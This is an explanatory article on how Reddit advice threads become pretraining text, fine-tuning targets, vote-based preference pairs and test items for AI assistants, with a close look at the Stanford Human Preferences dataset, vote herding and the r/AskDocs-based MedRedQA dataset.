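# Forum advice threads as training data for medical, legal and financial AI assistants

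## How an advice thread becomes training data

An advice thread is a forum post describing someone's problem, together with its replies and votes. On Reddit, users open these threads in topic forums called subreddits, strangers answer, and readers vote each post and reply up or down. The vote score is the upvotes minus the downvotes, starting from 1. People ask about symptoms, landlords and debts in these forums, and developers collect the threads to train language models, the systems behind chatbots. *The Pushshift Reddit Dataset* (Baumgartner, Zannettou and colleagues, 2020) describes a released archive of 651 million posts and 5.6 billion comments from 2005 to 2019, and several well-documented training sets draw on it.

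A thread can serve as raw text for a model's initial training, as a question paired with an example answer, as a comparison between two answers, or as a test question. Each use keeps only part of the thread.

### A tenant, a deposit and three replies

A tenant writes in a legal advice subreddit that she moved out seven weeks ago and her landlord still has her $1,400 deposit. She does not mention where she lives. Her post is about 900 characters long and gets replies from three people.

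| Who replies | Advice | Length | Vote score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ash | The landlord had thirty days, missed the deadline and now owes you double. Send a demand letter, then go to small claims court. | 620 characters | 212 |
| Bea | Which state are you in? The deadline and the penalty differ. | 90 characters | 40 |
| Cal, whose tag reads "property manager" | In some states the clock starts only when you give the landlord your new address in writing. Do that first. | 700 characters | 2 |

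Ash answers within the hour, and Cal answers a day later. On the third day the tenant updates her post to name her state. Ash then adds a one-line comment under the original reply, saying that the deadline in her state is sixty days, so the landlord is not late yet. Hardly anyone is still reading the thread, and the correction stays at a score of 1.

The fields in this thread's raw record, as Baumgartner and colleagues describe them, include the account name, the subreddit, the time of posting, the score, the time of any edit, the tag beside the user's name and the time at which the archive's software collected the item. None of these fields holds the asker's location, which is recorded only if somebody typed it. The collection time matters because a copy from the first day would contain Ash's reply but not the tenant's update or the correction.

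### Pretraining text

In pretraining, developers run a very large body of text through a new model and adjust its parameters, the numbers that determine its output, so that it predicts each next token (a word or piece of a word) more accurately. The layout of a thread affects what the model can learn from it. *Dolma* (2024), which describes an open corpus of three trillion tokens, compared three layouts on small models: every post and comment as its own document, comments joined into a dialogue with the post kept apart, and the whole thread as one document. Separate documents gave the best benchmark results, and the paper suggests that the artificial formatting needed to join the pieces may have hurt performance.

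Dolma's builders also removed posts under 400 characters, comments under 500, comments with a score below 3, and anything that its author had deleted or a moderator had removed. Applied to the deposit thread, these rules leave two unconnected documents: the tenant's question without an answer, and Ash's reply without the question, in which Ash says the landlord had thirty days and owes double. Bea's reply is too short, Cal's has too low a score, and Ash's correction fails both tests. Votes are used only for this filter, so among the comments that remain, one with a score of 3 counts the same as one with 212. The score cutoff had a precedent in WebText, the corpus behind GPT-2. OpenWebText2's *WebText Background* describes how OpenAI built that corpus from web pages linked in Reddit posts with a score of 3 or more.

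Other developers have kept conversations together. *Recipes for building an open-domain chatbot* (2020) describes training a model to predict each of 1.5 billion Reddit comments from the full thread leading up to it. With that layout, Ash's correction would appear with the claim it corrects, if it survived filtering. The benchmarks used to choose Dolma's layout measured general abilities such as commonsense sentence completion, so they are weak evidence about what advice loses when it is separated from its question.

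Developers may also rewrite threads before training on them. *Olmo 3* (2025), which describes a family of open models, used GPT-4o-mini to turn posts and comments from academically relevant subreddits into multiple-choice questions for a late phase of pretraining. These questions made up 5.9% of that phase's 100-billion-token mix. In a smaller trial, filling half of a 10-billion-token run with them raised scores on MMLU, a broad exam-style benchmark, by 3 points over a run on web text alone. A legal advice forum might not count as academically relevant. If the deposit thread were included, though, "thirty days" could easily become the answer marked correct, and a multiple-choice format leaves little room for Bea's point that the answer depends on the state.

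### Model answers and preference pairs

A pretrained model continues text, which is not the same as answering a question helpfully. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) describes the three-step method OpenAI used to address this gap in its InstructGPT models. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook with an edition dated September 2026, still organises the field around that method while adding newer ones.

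The first step is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains a model further to reproduce chosen answers to given questions. Ouyang and colleagues hired 40 contractors, who supplied the example answers and later rankings. With forum data, a stranger's reply replaces the contractor's answer. The tenant's post is the input *x*, Ash's reply is the target *y*, and training lowers the sum of −log *p*(next token of *y* | *x* and the tokens of *y* so far). That sum falls as the model gives Ash's wording a higher probability, whether or not thirty days is the right deadline.

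*TuringAdvice* (Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues, 2020) built a training set of this kind. It kept posts that scored at least 10, and replies that scored at least 10 and at least a tenth as much as the top reply. Since Ash's reply scored 212, the others need about 21. Bea's reply scores enough, so the question appears twice, once with Ash's confident answer and once with Bea's request for the missing fact. Cal's reply and the correction score too low to be included. The models received the post's subreddit, date, title and body, but not the score, the replier's name or the tag that identified Cal as a property manager.

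A preference pair consists of two answers to one question and a label marking which is preferred. For InstructGPT, contractors ranked model-written answers. With forum data, votes can supply the label, as they do in the Stanford Human Preferences dataset. Ash's reply *a* beats Cal's reply *c* by 212 votes to 2. The label records the order but not the reasons for it, such as Ash having replied a day earlier.

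Developers can use the pair in two ways. One is to train a reward model, a separate model that gives each answer a score *r*, by minimising −log σ(*r*(*x*, *a*) − *r*(*x*, *c*)). The function σ turns a gap between scores into a probability: equal scores mean a 50% chance that *a* is the preferred answer, and a gap of 2 means about 88%. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model so that its own answers earn high scores. The alternative is direct preference optimisation (DPO), which needs no separate reward model. The method in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) minimises

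−log σ( β log[π(*a*|*x*) / π₀(*a*|*x*)] − β log[π(*c*|*x*) / π₀(*c*|*x*)] ),

where π is the probability that the model in training gives to an answer, π₀ is the probability from a frozen copy of the starting model, and β sets how strongly training holds the model near that copy. In words, DPO makes Ash's reply more likely relative to Cal's than it was at the start. By either route Cal's advice, which pretraining filters and SFT filters would simply have discarded, now has an active role as the example to move away from. On the facts of this thread it was the safer advice.

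### Test questions, and looking a thread up

Developers and researchers also use threads to test models. They use the post as the prompt and often judge the model's answer against the top reply. *Recognition Without Authorization* (2026) gave four models the body of each of 11,565 forum posts, without the title, to see what kind of advice they offered by default. If a tenant had named her state only in the title, the models would not have seen it.

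Zellers and colleagues drew their test questions from posts less than two weeks old. They cut out later updates as best they could and skipped edited replies. Both choices make sense for a fair comparison, because a model should get the same information as the human adviser. In the deposit thread, the same choices also remove the tenant's state and leave Ash's original reply as the reference answer, because Ash corrected it in a separate comment instead of editing it.

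A thread used to test a model should not also be in its training data, because the model may have memorised the reply. The Olmo 3 team searched its late-phase training data for word sequences that matched its benchmarks, extended each match in both directions, and removed documents with too much overlap. This works only for tests the developer knows about, so it doesn't cover a forum post that an outside researcher picks as a test two years later.

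Training on a thread changes the model's parameters. The model then answers without the thread's text in its input and has no built-in record of which threads shaped the answer. Retrieval, which means looking up a thread at answer time, leaves the parameters unchanged and adds the thread's text to the input with the user's question. The system can then show the thread's date, score and link, and can use a correction made the day before.

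### Forum epistemics

Most of the information lost when the deposit thread becomes training data is relevant to how far anyone should believe Ash. Forum epistemics is a useful name for a forum's habits of belief, meaning what its members treat as evidence, how much doubt they express and which errors they share. In the invented thread, a flat statement outscored a clarifying question by 212 to 40. Experiments are needed to test whether real forums reward certainty in this way and whether models pick up the habit.

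The cases raise four questions. The first is whether the labels are right, since a high score may reflect timing or tone as much as accuracy. The second is whether the answer fits the place where the asker lives. Ash's reply would have been good advice in another state. This error can be called jurisdiction mismatch, and votes from people elsewhere won't reliably catch it, however many there are. The third is whether the model reproduces the forum's confidence along with its mistakes. The fourth is whether anyone can trace a piece of advice to its author once the name, the date and the later correction are gone.

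### TuringAdvice and what came after

In the first large attempt to train models to give advice using such threads, data was plentiful but the models' results were discouraging. Zellers and colleagues collected 616,000 pieces of advice on 188,000 situations from ten subreddits, most of them about relationships and everyday life, but also including r/LegalAdvice and a technical support forum. They fine-tuned several models on this collection and tested them on 200 situations that Reddit users posted between 28 October and 7 November 2020. For each situation, three paid crowd workers compared a model's advice with the top-scoring Reddit reply without knowing which was which, and the majority decided the winner. A model whose advice was as good as the top reply would win 50% of the time.

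| Source of advice | Preferred to the top Reddit reply |
|---|---|
| Second-ranked Reddit reply | 41% |
| T5-11B, fine-tuned | 14.5% |
| Grover-Mega, fine-tuned | 4.5% |
| GPT-3, prompted only | 4% |
| Lookup of the most similar old thread | 4% |
| Fixed templates | 2.5% |

T5-11B was a Google model with 11 billion parameters. It scored 9% on the *TuringAdvice* (2021) leaderboard in an earlier round, in February 2020. Zellers and colleagues partly attribute the difference between rounds to looser screening of the workers, and the error bars overlap. GPT-3 was much larger, but OpenAI had not opened it to fine-tuning, so the researchers gave it a prompt that imitated a Reddit page, including a reply with 533 points. Workers rated about 10% of its advice dangerous, compared with 3% for T5.

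In one test post, a manager in New Jersey wrote that their employer had banned eating indoors during a Covid outbreak and that they could not leave the site. The top Reddit reply said that the state does not require meal breaks for adult employees, and suggested asking for heaters in the outdoor tent. T5's reply asked whether there was a reason the manager couldn't leave, although the post had already explained this. GPT-3's reply referred to a restaurant that wasn't in the post. The lookup system tied with GPT-3 even though it used a very crude form of retrieval, matching posts by the words they shared. For this post, it returned an old reply about drunkenness and sexual consent.

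Models did especially badly on legal questions in both rounds, though the samples were small. The researchers acknowledge that the workers were probably not lawyers. The test could therefore catch obvious nonsense but not a plausible wrong deadline, and Ash's reply would have scored well on it.

Those results are out of date as a measure of what models can do. Kumar, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *When AI Gives Advice*, repeated the comparison with GPT-4o and GPT-5 on 50 posts from r/getdisciplined, a forum about self-discipline. The 161 raters worked in advice-giving jobs such as teaching, coaching and human resources, and did not know which answers came from models. They ranked both models clearly above the top-voted Reddit reply, and the gap widened when they considered the benefit over several months. Because some of the posts may have been in the models' training data, the team also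 ran a small check on 20 posts from November 2025. Three of the researchers rated the answers, and GPT-4o again came out ahead.

The reversal since 2020 is too large to dismiss, but it concerns how good advice seems to a reader. Kumar and colleagues did not check the answers for safety or follow anyone who acted on them, and a question about procrastination doesn't test whether an adviser gets a legal deadline right. Length may also have made GPT-4o's replies seem better. In a subset of 25 posts, they averaged 191 words, while the top Reddit replies averaged 113. Advice that makes a good impression also doesn't necessarily change what people do. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants decided on a donation after talking to a chatbot, another person or nobody. Participants found the chatbots more rational, trustworthy,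 convincing and sycophantic than the human advisers, but donations did not differ between the three groups.

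## Votes as preference labels: the Stanford Human Preferences dataset

Kumar and colleagues had to recruit people to rank advice, whereas the Stanford Human Preferences dataset (SHP) derives preference pairs from Reddit users' votes. The Stanford researchers Kawin Ethayarajh, Heidi Zhang, Yizhong Wang and Dan Jurafsky built SHP mainly for training reward models. They last updated its documentation page, called a dataset card, in March 2023.

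SHP contains 385,563 pairs from 18 subreddits, including 7,219 from r/AskDocs, where people ask about their health, and 23,287 from r/legaladvice. None of the 18 is about personal finance. Two cooking forums supply a quarter of the pairs, and r/AskScienceFiction, where users answer questions about fictional worlds, supplies more than r/legaladvice does. A successor, SHP-2, has 4.8 million pairs in 129 subject areas, drawn from Reddit and the question-and-answer network Stack Exchange.

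### Which threads and replies qualify

The Stanford team chose forums with at least 100,000 subscribers where people ask questions, value helpful replies and expect some objectivity. Because Reddit makes it hard to retrieve more than a forum's top 1,000 posts, the team started with those and used Reddit's search to find 25 similar posts for each, up to 7,500 posts per forum.

The Stanford Human Preferences dataset includes only unedited posts from before 2023 with a score of at least 10. It includes up to 50 direct replies to each post, and each reply must have a score of at least 2, which means at least one reader upvoted it. It excludes replies by the asker, by moderators and from deleted accounts. SocialFinanceQA, a dataset of financial threads, also uses score thresholds.

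The tenant's deposit thread would not qualify for SHP because she edited her post to name her state. Excluding edited posts makes sense because an edit can make a sensible earlier reply look foolish, but it also removes threads in which the asker added a missing fact. Even if she had never edited the post, SHP would still exclude Ash's correction because it was a reply to a reply and had a score of 1. SHP also has no field for the tag that identified Cal as a property manager.

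### Which reply came first

Early comments tend to collect more votes because more people see them. Ash answered a day before Cal, so a score of 212 against 2 is weak evidence that Ash's advice was better. The Stanford team therefore kept a pair only if the later comment had the higher score. Because that comment scored higher despite having less time to collect votes, the team infers that readers preferred it.

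The dataset card is inconsistent about which comment came first. Its introduction gives the argument above, but its selection rules require the preferred comment to have been written "no later than" the other, which is the reverse. The `seconds_difference` field shows that the introduction is correct, because it records how long after the losing comment the preferred one appeared, and its value is never negative.

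The dataset-hosting site DagsHub has a copy of the card with a complete example. Someone on r/AskCulinary asks how to take raspberries apart down to the seeds. The preferred comment suggests Pectinex, an enzyme product, and scored 340. The other comment, about how raspberry stains fade from a dress, scored 166 and was posted two seconds earlier. The preferred comment is the later one, as the introduction says, so the selection rule has the order backwards.

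Under the correct rule, Ash's win over Cal never enters the dataset. The first reply to a post, however correct and popular, can appear only as the losing answer, unless another comment arrived in the same second. A reward model may also learn to favour habits common in late replies, such as referring to other comments, whether or not those habits improve the advice.

A two-second head start gives almost no advantage, so the raspberry pair is in effect a plain comparison of scores. Reddit's default order depends on votes, so a comment that gains an early lead can stay more visible. The rule removes the advantage of posting first, but a few lucky early votes can still decide the label.

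### From a vote to a reward

The usual way to train a reward model on such pairs is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons. It assumes that each answer has a single underlying score *r*, and that the chance of answer *A* beating answer *B* depends only on the difference between their scores:

P(*A* beats *B* | *x*) = e^*r*(*x*,*A*) / (e^*r*(*x*,*A*) + e^*r*(*x*,*B*)) = σ(*r*(*x*,*A*) − *r*(*x*,*B*))

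Here *x* is the post and σ is the function from the previous section. The training loss in that section is the negative logarithm of this probability for the recorded winner. Lambert describes this kind of reward model as the most common, and *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (2026) still treats it as the standard procedure.

If a reward model early in training scores the Pectinex comment in the raspberry pair at 0.5 and the stain comment at 1.2, the difference is −0.7. The model therefore assigns Pectinex a 33% probability of being preferred, and the loss is −ln 0.33, or about 1.10. Training then raises the first score and lowers the second in proportion to the model's error, 1 − 0.33 = 0.67. If the scores later reach 1.5 and −0.5, the difference is 2, the probability is 88% and the loss is 0.13. The error is then only 0.12, so training adjusts the scores less.

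This calculation does not use the vote scores of 340 and 166. If 506 people had compared the two comments and 340 had chosen Pectinex, the best-fitting difference would be ln(340/166), or about 0.72, which corresponds to a 67% chance of winning. SHP's label records only that Pectinex won, so a larger difference always fits that label better. A win by 340 to 339 would produce the same label and have the same effect. The Stanford team therefore suggests training only on pairs in which the winner's score is at least some multiple of the loser's, such as twice. The raspberry pair just meets that threshold, with a ratio of 2.05.

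Rating advice with a single score per answer requires a strong assumption. If the post doesn't name the state, the reward model has to give Ash's reply one score for all states, though the reply is right in some and wrong in others.

### What 72% accuracy measures

The Stanford team reports that FLAN-T5-xl, a Google language model with 3 billion parameters, reaches 72–73% accuracy after fine-tuning on SHP, with a range of 65% to 80% across individual forums. The team also released two preference models, SteamSHP-XL and the smaller SteamSHP-Large, which it trained on SHP and helpfulness data from the AI company Anthropic. Unlike a Bradley-Terry reward model, SteamSHP takes both answers as input and outputs "A" or "B". To score a single answer, a developer pairs it with an empty one and uses the probability of "A" as the score.

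The model card for Stanford NLP's *SteamSHP-Large* lists accuracy by forum. These are some of the results, beside each forum's share of SHP:

| Forum | Pairs in SHP | SteamSHP-Large accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| r/legaladvice | 23,287 | 79.6% |
| r/AskVet | 3,694 | 77.0% |
| r/AskHR | 9,331 | 75.1% |
| r/AskCulinary | 50,367 | 72.0% |
| r/AskDocs | 7,219 | 69.2% |
| r/AskBaking | 47,647 | 66.6% |

Accuracy here means agreement with Reddit's votes on pairs the model did not see in training. Guessing would give about 50%. If voters on r/legaladvice preferred a reply with the wrong filing deadline, a model would have to rank that reply higher too to be counted as correct. The high figure for r/legaladvice means its votes are easier to predict than those on r/AskDocs. This may be because good legal answers are easy to recognise or because voters there consistently like a certain style, but the accuracy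 figure can't show which.

For predicting people's preferences, 72% is respectable. In *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources*, a language model judge agreed with human labels on 68% of pairs from a chatbot comparison site, although the two datasets are too different to compare closely.

The models' limited input length is a particular problem for advice. The Stanford team found that training failed on inputs longer than 512 tokens, roughly a page of text, and recommended shortening the post while leaving the replies intact. But in a medical or legal thread, the post contains the asker's age, medicines, dates and location. A model trained on shortened posts may have to choose between two answers without the facts that determine which is right.

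The SteamSHP-Large card includes a demonstration in which someone has received 50 pounds of limes instead of five. One reply suggests freezing the juice and zest in small quantities. The model picks the other reply, "Lime marmalade lol". This is a single, low-stakes example, but a developer could use the same model to score answers about medicines.

The Stanford researchers warn that the preferred response is not necessarily the more factual one. They note that most comments cite no sources, except in r/AskHistorians, where moderators expect citations. They advise against using SHP to reduce harm, and note that Reddit's users are disproportionately male and from developed, Western, English-speaking countries. On the SteamSHP card, they add that misinformation in the training data may carry over into the model's predictions.

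Researchers still use SteamSHP-Large for evaluation. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) uses its verdicts to measure alignment quality in experiments on four SHP forums. A language model can do better on such a test by writing more like a popular commenter. One alternative is to measure popularity and correctness separately. LMArena, which runs the comparison site Chatbot Arena, does this in a benchmark for reward models. The benchmark has 16,038 human preference pairs and 2,555 prompts whose sampled answers have verifiable correctness labels.

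### Votes that follow votes

Reddit shows people a comment's score before they vote, which can lead to herding, the tendency of voters to follow earlier votes. The strength of this effect can't be measured from ordinary voting records alone, because a comment with a high early score may keep gaining votes simply by being good. Muchnik, Aral and Taylor solved this problem in *Social Influence Bias* (2013) by assigning first votes at random.

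The researchers worked with an unnamed news discussion site that closely resembled Reddit. According to Smithsonian Magazine's *Science Shows How Reddit Users Are Like Sheep*, between December 2010 and May 2011 they randomly gave 4,049 new comments an upvote and 1,942 a downvote, and left 95,290 alone. Users then rated the comments 308,515 times.

The next person to see an artificially upvoted comment was 32% more likely to upvote it than a comment in the control group. The advantage accumulated, raising final scores by 25% on average. According to MIT News, these comments were also 30% more likely to reach a very high score. Artificial downvotes had no matching effect because enough users responded with upvotes to cancel them out.

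According to the forum post *Meta*, the paper says the site did not sort comments by popularity, so better placement on the page can't explain the 25% gain. Taylor (2013), in *Science paper on Social Influence Bias*, writes that at least part of the effect came from people changing their opinion of a comment, in addition to more people voting. Muchnik and colleagues found herding in politics, business, and culture and society, but could not detect it in economics, IT, general news or a category called "fun". None of these categories covers personal advice, so the size of the effect on a legal or medical forum is uncertain.

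A later experiment on Reddit itself produced a different pattern. Glenski and Weninger (2016), in *Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments*, cast random votes on 61,794 posts and 67,534 comments between September 2013 and January 2014, and left 31,225 posts and 28,952 comments alone for comparison. An upvote raised a post's final score by 11% on average, but did not significantly raise the average score of a comment. Upvoted comments did differ from the comparison group in tests of the whole distribution of scores. A single downvote cut comments' final scores by 37.4% on average. Votes on comments had less effect when they came later.

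Glenski and Weninger suggest that visibility explains the harm from downvotes. Reddit showed only the top 200 comments by default, so in a busy thread one early downvote could push a comment out of view. They drew comments from fast-rising posts across the site, where crowding is worse than in a typical advice thread. Their experiment is still the more relevant one for SHP, because SHP's labels come from Reddit comments. It suggests that the main damage may be to comments that never appear in the dataset, because a good reply that disappears from view after an early downvote won't reach the minimum score of 2.

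The score-ratio filter helps against herding of the size that Muchnik and colleagues measured. An average boost of 25% can reverse the order of two comments with similar scores, but not a true lead of two to one. Some runs of votes were much larger than that average, though. The filter also doesn't remove errors that most voters share, because a popular misconception can win by a wide margin.

### Popular answers and correct answers

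In *Social Media and Dermatology During the COVID-19 Pandemic*, Aboul-Fettouh, Lee and colleagues (2023) collected 300 posts in which users of two Reddit skin forums shared a photograph and asked for a diagnosis. For each post, they took the highest-voted comment that named a condition. Three board-certified dermatologists made their own diagnoses and graded the comment.

In 31% of cases, the top comment named a condition that none of the three dermatologists had suggested. Top comments averaged 3.28 out of 5 for accuracy and, on a separate scale where 5 was worst, 2.33 for being misleading or dangerous. All three dermatologists agreed on a diagnosis for only 52.3% of the posts, and they recommended seeing a dermatologist in person in 88.6% of their assessments. A photograph and a few lines of history often gave too little information, so some of the disagreement reflects the difficulty of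 the cases. The dermatologists could also see the Reddit comment as they worked, which may have made their diagnoses more likely to match it.

These results mean a top comment is a poor substitute for a diagnosis. They don't show how often SHP's labels are wrong, because the team graded only top comments, and a top comment with a mediocre grade might still be the best in its thread. To test the labels directly, experts would have to grade both comments in each pair without seeing the votes.

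Someone reading a thread also sees more than its top comment. *Health Advice from Internet Discussion Forums*, a 2016 study, includes a Reddit thread in which a parent posted a photograph of a child's spots and asked whether they were chickenpox. The thread received the worst ratings in the study, and four of seven expert raters thought its information inaccurate, but six of the seven doubted that it would lead to harmful behaviour. Several commenters had told the parent to see a doctor, and the parent did. A preference pair contains only two of a thread's comments. "See a doctor" might enter the dataset as a losing answer, or not at all if it scored too low.

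### Do voters reward confidence?

In the invented deposit thread, Ash's flat statement outscored Bea's question about which state the tenant lived in. In *What's in My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) found a similar tendency in SHP. They first turned each reply in a pair into a list of numbers representing its meaning, and subtracted one list from the other. They then trained a sparse autoencoder, a small network that breaks these differences into a few recurring features, and had a language model describe each feature in words. Finally, they estimated how much each feature changed a reply's chance of winning, holding the difference in length constant.

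| Feature of a reply in SHP | Change in win rate |
|---|---|
| Anecdotes or encouragement instead of practical guidance | +10 points |
| A definitive, unqualified answer | +8 points |
| Informal language or slang | +7 points |
| A joke or one-liner instead of advice | +3 points |

An 8-point advantage matters when a developer trains on hundreds of thousands of pairs, because the reward model will learn to use any feature that reliably predicts the label. The preference also appears outside Reddit. In Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, where people compared answers written by a chatbot, Movva and colleagues found that direct advice won 7 points more often than clarifying questions, and that expressing uncertainty or deflecting reduced an answer's chances of winning by 14 points. In PRISM, however, which includes conversations about contested values, asserting a definitive opinion reduced a reply's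 chances by 8 points.

These are correlations, and people who know the answer may also write with more confidence, in which case voters would be rewarding knowledge as well as tone. Movva and colleagues removed questions with objectively correct answers and kept the ambiguous ones, so their estimate is good evidence that definitive replies do better in SHP but may not apply to a question about a legal deadline. Testing whether readers would choose a confident wrong answer over a hesitant right one would require an experiment that varies the wording and the facts separately.

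### The case for votes

Votes have several advantages over paid labels. They are plentiful and cost developers little, and the questions come from people who need an answer rather than from contractors inventing prompts. Far more people have also seen a comment with a score of 340 than the handful who usually label a preference pair. Bad replies often get downvotes or no votes. MIT News quotes Sinan Aral, one of the researchers behind the herding experiment, arguing for better-designed systems for combining opinions rather than for abandoning them.

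The argument from many judges has a mathematical basis in Condorcet's jury theorem, an eighteenth-century result about majority voting. Suppose that 101 people vote independently and each has a 60% chance of recognising the better of two answers. The majority will be right about 98% of the time. If each has only a 40% chance, because most of them share a misconception, the majority will be right about 2% of the time. Extra voters help only if the typical voter is more likely than not to be right. The theorem also assumes that people vote independently, and herding makes their votes less independent. Voters on an advice forum also have less at stake than the asker, and most never learn how the advice turned out.

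Random mistakes in votes are less of a concern than a consistent preference for confidence or jokes, which is harder to deal with because collecting more votes reinforces it. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers swapped the winner and loser in a random share of HH-RLHF's pairs before training reward models. Swapping between a sixth and a third of the labels, depending on the model, halved the average gap between the scores of preferred and rejected answers. With half swapped, the labels carried no information about preference, but the reward models still tended to favour longer answers. Votes can therefore be fairly noisy and still be useful, although the AdvisorQA paper, which introduces another dataset of advice threads, reports noise in the votes on low-ranked replies.

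The argument from scale has also weakened. In *Human or Synthetic?*, Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026) used language models to produce preference pairs for about one cent each, and compared them with pairs from several human sources, including SHP. They fine-tuned three open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, first on the preferred answers and then on the pairs using DPO. A separate language model judged the tuned models' answers against reference answers from HH-RLHF's helpfulness test set.

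All three models performed worse than their untrained baselines after training on SHP. HelpSteer3, in which annotators followed written guidelines to compare assistant answers, gave steadily better results with more data. Banerjee and colleagues combined the usual remedies for SHP by keeping only four question-and-answer forums, taking one pair per post and requiring the winner to have more than twice the loser's score. The gap remained. They suggest that Reddit scores reflect visibility, humour and community norms as well as helpfulness, that forum comments don't read like an assistant's answers, and that SHP gave the models an inconsistent target for length.

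Banerjee and colleagues mostly blame the votes, but their design makes that hard to establish. SFT taught the models to write like Reddit commenters before DPO used the comparisons, and the judge compared their output with a chatbot's answers, so even perfect votes might have produced a poor result. A developer who uses SHP only to train a reward model, as intended, avoids the SFT step. The four forums that Banerjee and colleagues kept were about academia, baking, engineering and philosophy, so their filtered test included no medical or legal advice.

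## Medical threads answered by verified doctors: r/AskDocs and MedRedQA

SHP's preference pairs from r/AskDocs treat all commenters alike, although the forum marks which ones are doctors. Anyone can answer a question there, but people who work in health care can also submit their credentials to the moderators, who check them and put a tag such as "physician" beside the username. Reddit users call these tags flair, and flair granted after a credential check is called verified flair.

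Researchers at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, and the Australian National University built MedRedQA from r/AskDocs threads, using that flair to choose the answers. Nguyen, Karimi and colleagues (2023) describe it in *MedRedQA for Medical Consumer Question Answering* as the largest English dataset for answering the public's medical questions.

### What verified flair shows

Nobles, Leas and colleagues (2020), in *Examining Peer-to-Peer and Patient-Provider Interactions on a Social Media Community*, counted 356 physicians on r/AskDocs from its opening in July 2013 to the end of 2018. These physicians wrote 83,180 comments, 12% of the total. Gupta (2025), in *AskDoc*, found that 1,641 physicians wrote 30% of the comments between January 2020 and May 2022. Half of the posts in that period still got no reply from anyone except the asker. The average physician wrote 234 comments in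 the first period and 77 in the second, so a fairly small group's habits can shape a dataset drawn from the forum.

The flair belongs to an account and appears beside whatever its owner writes, on any medical subject. Some tags name a specialty, such as dermatology, but others read only "physician", so a psychiatrist answering a question about a rash could have the same tag as a dermatologist. Cornelisse, Kousa and colleagues (2026), in *Development and Pilot Evaluation of a Standardized and Accessible Rubric (OMNI)*, collected replies with the "physician" tag but could not learn the writers' specialties or experience, and did not check the credentials themselves.

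The "physician" label also doesn't show where the doctor practises. The forum's posting instructions, which Gupta quotes, list age, sex, height, weight, race, symptoms, medicines and drug use as details to include, but not location. A doctor may therefore give advice that doesn't fit the asker's country, a medical version of jurisdiction mismatch. *Comparing Physician and Artificial Intelligence Chatbot Responses to Patient Questions* (Ayers, Poliak and colleagues, 2023) includes an exchange about someone who had splashed bleach in an eye. The physician's reply included the US Poison Control telephone number, which would not have helped an asker in the UK.

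The doctor also can't examine the patient, order a test or read the medical record, but forum advice can still be valuable. Nobles and colleagues describe a person with a cluster of painful bumps who had been diagnosed with a bacterial infection. A physician on the forum recognised shingles and explained what to do. The asker later reported that an in-person second opinion had confirmed it.

### From 600,000 posts to 51,000 answers

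Nguyen and colleagues collected about 600,000 posts and 1.7 million comments from July 2013 to April 2022. They report that a third of the posts had a comment and that verified professionals wrote 20% of the replies. The one-third figure is doubtful, because the paper also gives a median of three comments per post, which is impossible if two thirds had none. The collection may also be incomplete. Snell, Westhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Large Language Models in Building a Structured Dataset*, found over a million r/AskDocs posts in an archive that runs only six months longer, and they warn that their own source has gaps.

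MedRedQA excludes posts that moderators had taken down, posts by banned users or bots, posts of fewer than five words and posts with images. To protect privacy, it also excludes posts whose authors had since deleted them or closed their accounts. Each answer is the post's highest-scoring comment from a verified physician, and had to score above 1. This left 51,000 pairs, about one for every twelve posts.

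"Physician" may be too narrow a term for the people who wrote the answers. The paper counts 71 occupations among the forum's verified experts, and it says the phrase "I'm not a doctor" appears in the training answers because not all of the experts are doctors.

A similar rule would reverse the results of the earlier filters on the tenant's deposit thread. If moderators had verified Cal's credential as a property manager, the rule would keep Cal's reply, which scored 2, and exclude Ash's, which had 212 votes.

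Votes also do less to select answers than the rule implies. Ayers and colleagues sampled 195 r/AskDocs exchanges in which a physician had replied, and 182 of them had only one physician's reply. In most threads, the top-scoring physician comment is therefore probably the only physician comment. It needs just one upvote to be included, and the voter may know no medicine. The filter does not check whether the advice was right, was within the doctor's field or is still current. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that they did not review the answers directly, and assume that votes and expertise together keep out most of the bad ones.

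The exclusions change the mix of questions. Skin problems were the most common topic in the posts that Nobles and colleagues studied, and people often attached a photograph, so MedRedQA loses many of these posts. It probably also loses a disproportionate share of embarrassing questions, because people who ask them are more likely to use a temporary account and delete it afterwards. Its format of one question and one answer also leaves out what happened next. In the shingles thread, it would drop the asker's report that a second doctor had confirmed the diagnosis, which is the best evidence that the advice was correct.

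Nguyen and colleagues obtained the forum's approval. Instead of the text, they distribute a script that downloads the threads, so that people can still withdraw their posts. They leave out usernames, which protects the doctors and patients but also means that a developer can't tell from the dataset how many answers came from one prolific doctor.

### Short answers and "see a doctor"

Without the flair, little in the wording of a doctor's reply identifies it as a doctor's. Nguyen and colleagues found that medical terms made up 35% of the experts' words and 36% of other users'. A classifier did detect some differences. Laypeople more often wrote in the first person and mentioned Covid by name, while experts more often addressed the reader and used general words such as "virus". Replies from both groups averaged just over 50 tokens, and the most common advice from both was to see a doctor.

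The team fine-tuned several versions of T5-large, a Google language model, on the experts' answers. They then compared the models' answers with the experts' using MoverScore, which estimates how close two texts are in meaning, and Rouge-1, which counts shared words. The best model, Flan-T5, improved from 0.501 to 0.507 on MoverScore and from 0.075 to 0.096 on Rouge-1. These gains are small, and scores varied far more between individual answers.

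Training had a clearer effect on length, shortening Flan-T5's answers from about 17 words to about 10. One typical output was "You need to see a doctor." The human expert who replied to the same post asked what the patient had learned about herpes after being diagnosed, suggested an appointment and mentioned that other people on Reddit had gone through the same thing.

The dermatologists' assessments in the study by Aboul-Fettouh and colleagues suggest that "see a doctor" is often the right advice. A doctor who gives this advice has read the post and judged that the problem needs an examination. But the phrase is so common in the training answers that a model can reduce its loss by giving it a high probability whatever the symptoms are.

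Reassurance is harder for a model to learn safely because many experts gave it without explaining their reasoning. They wrote something like "this is normal", or told a person that a set of lab results gave no reason for concern, so the model has to work out from other examples which numbers are worrying. Nguyen and colleagues found cases in which Flan-T5 called a finding abnormal when the expert had called it normal.

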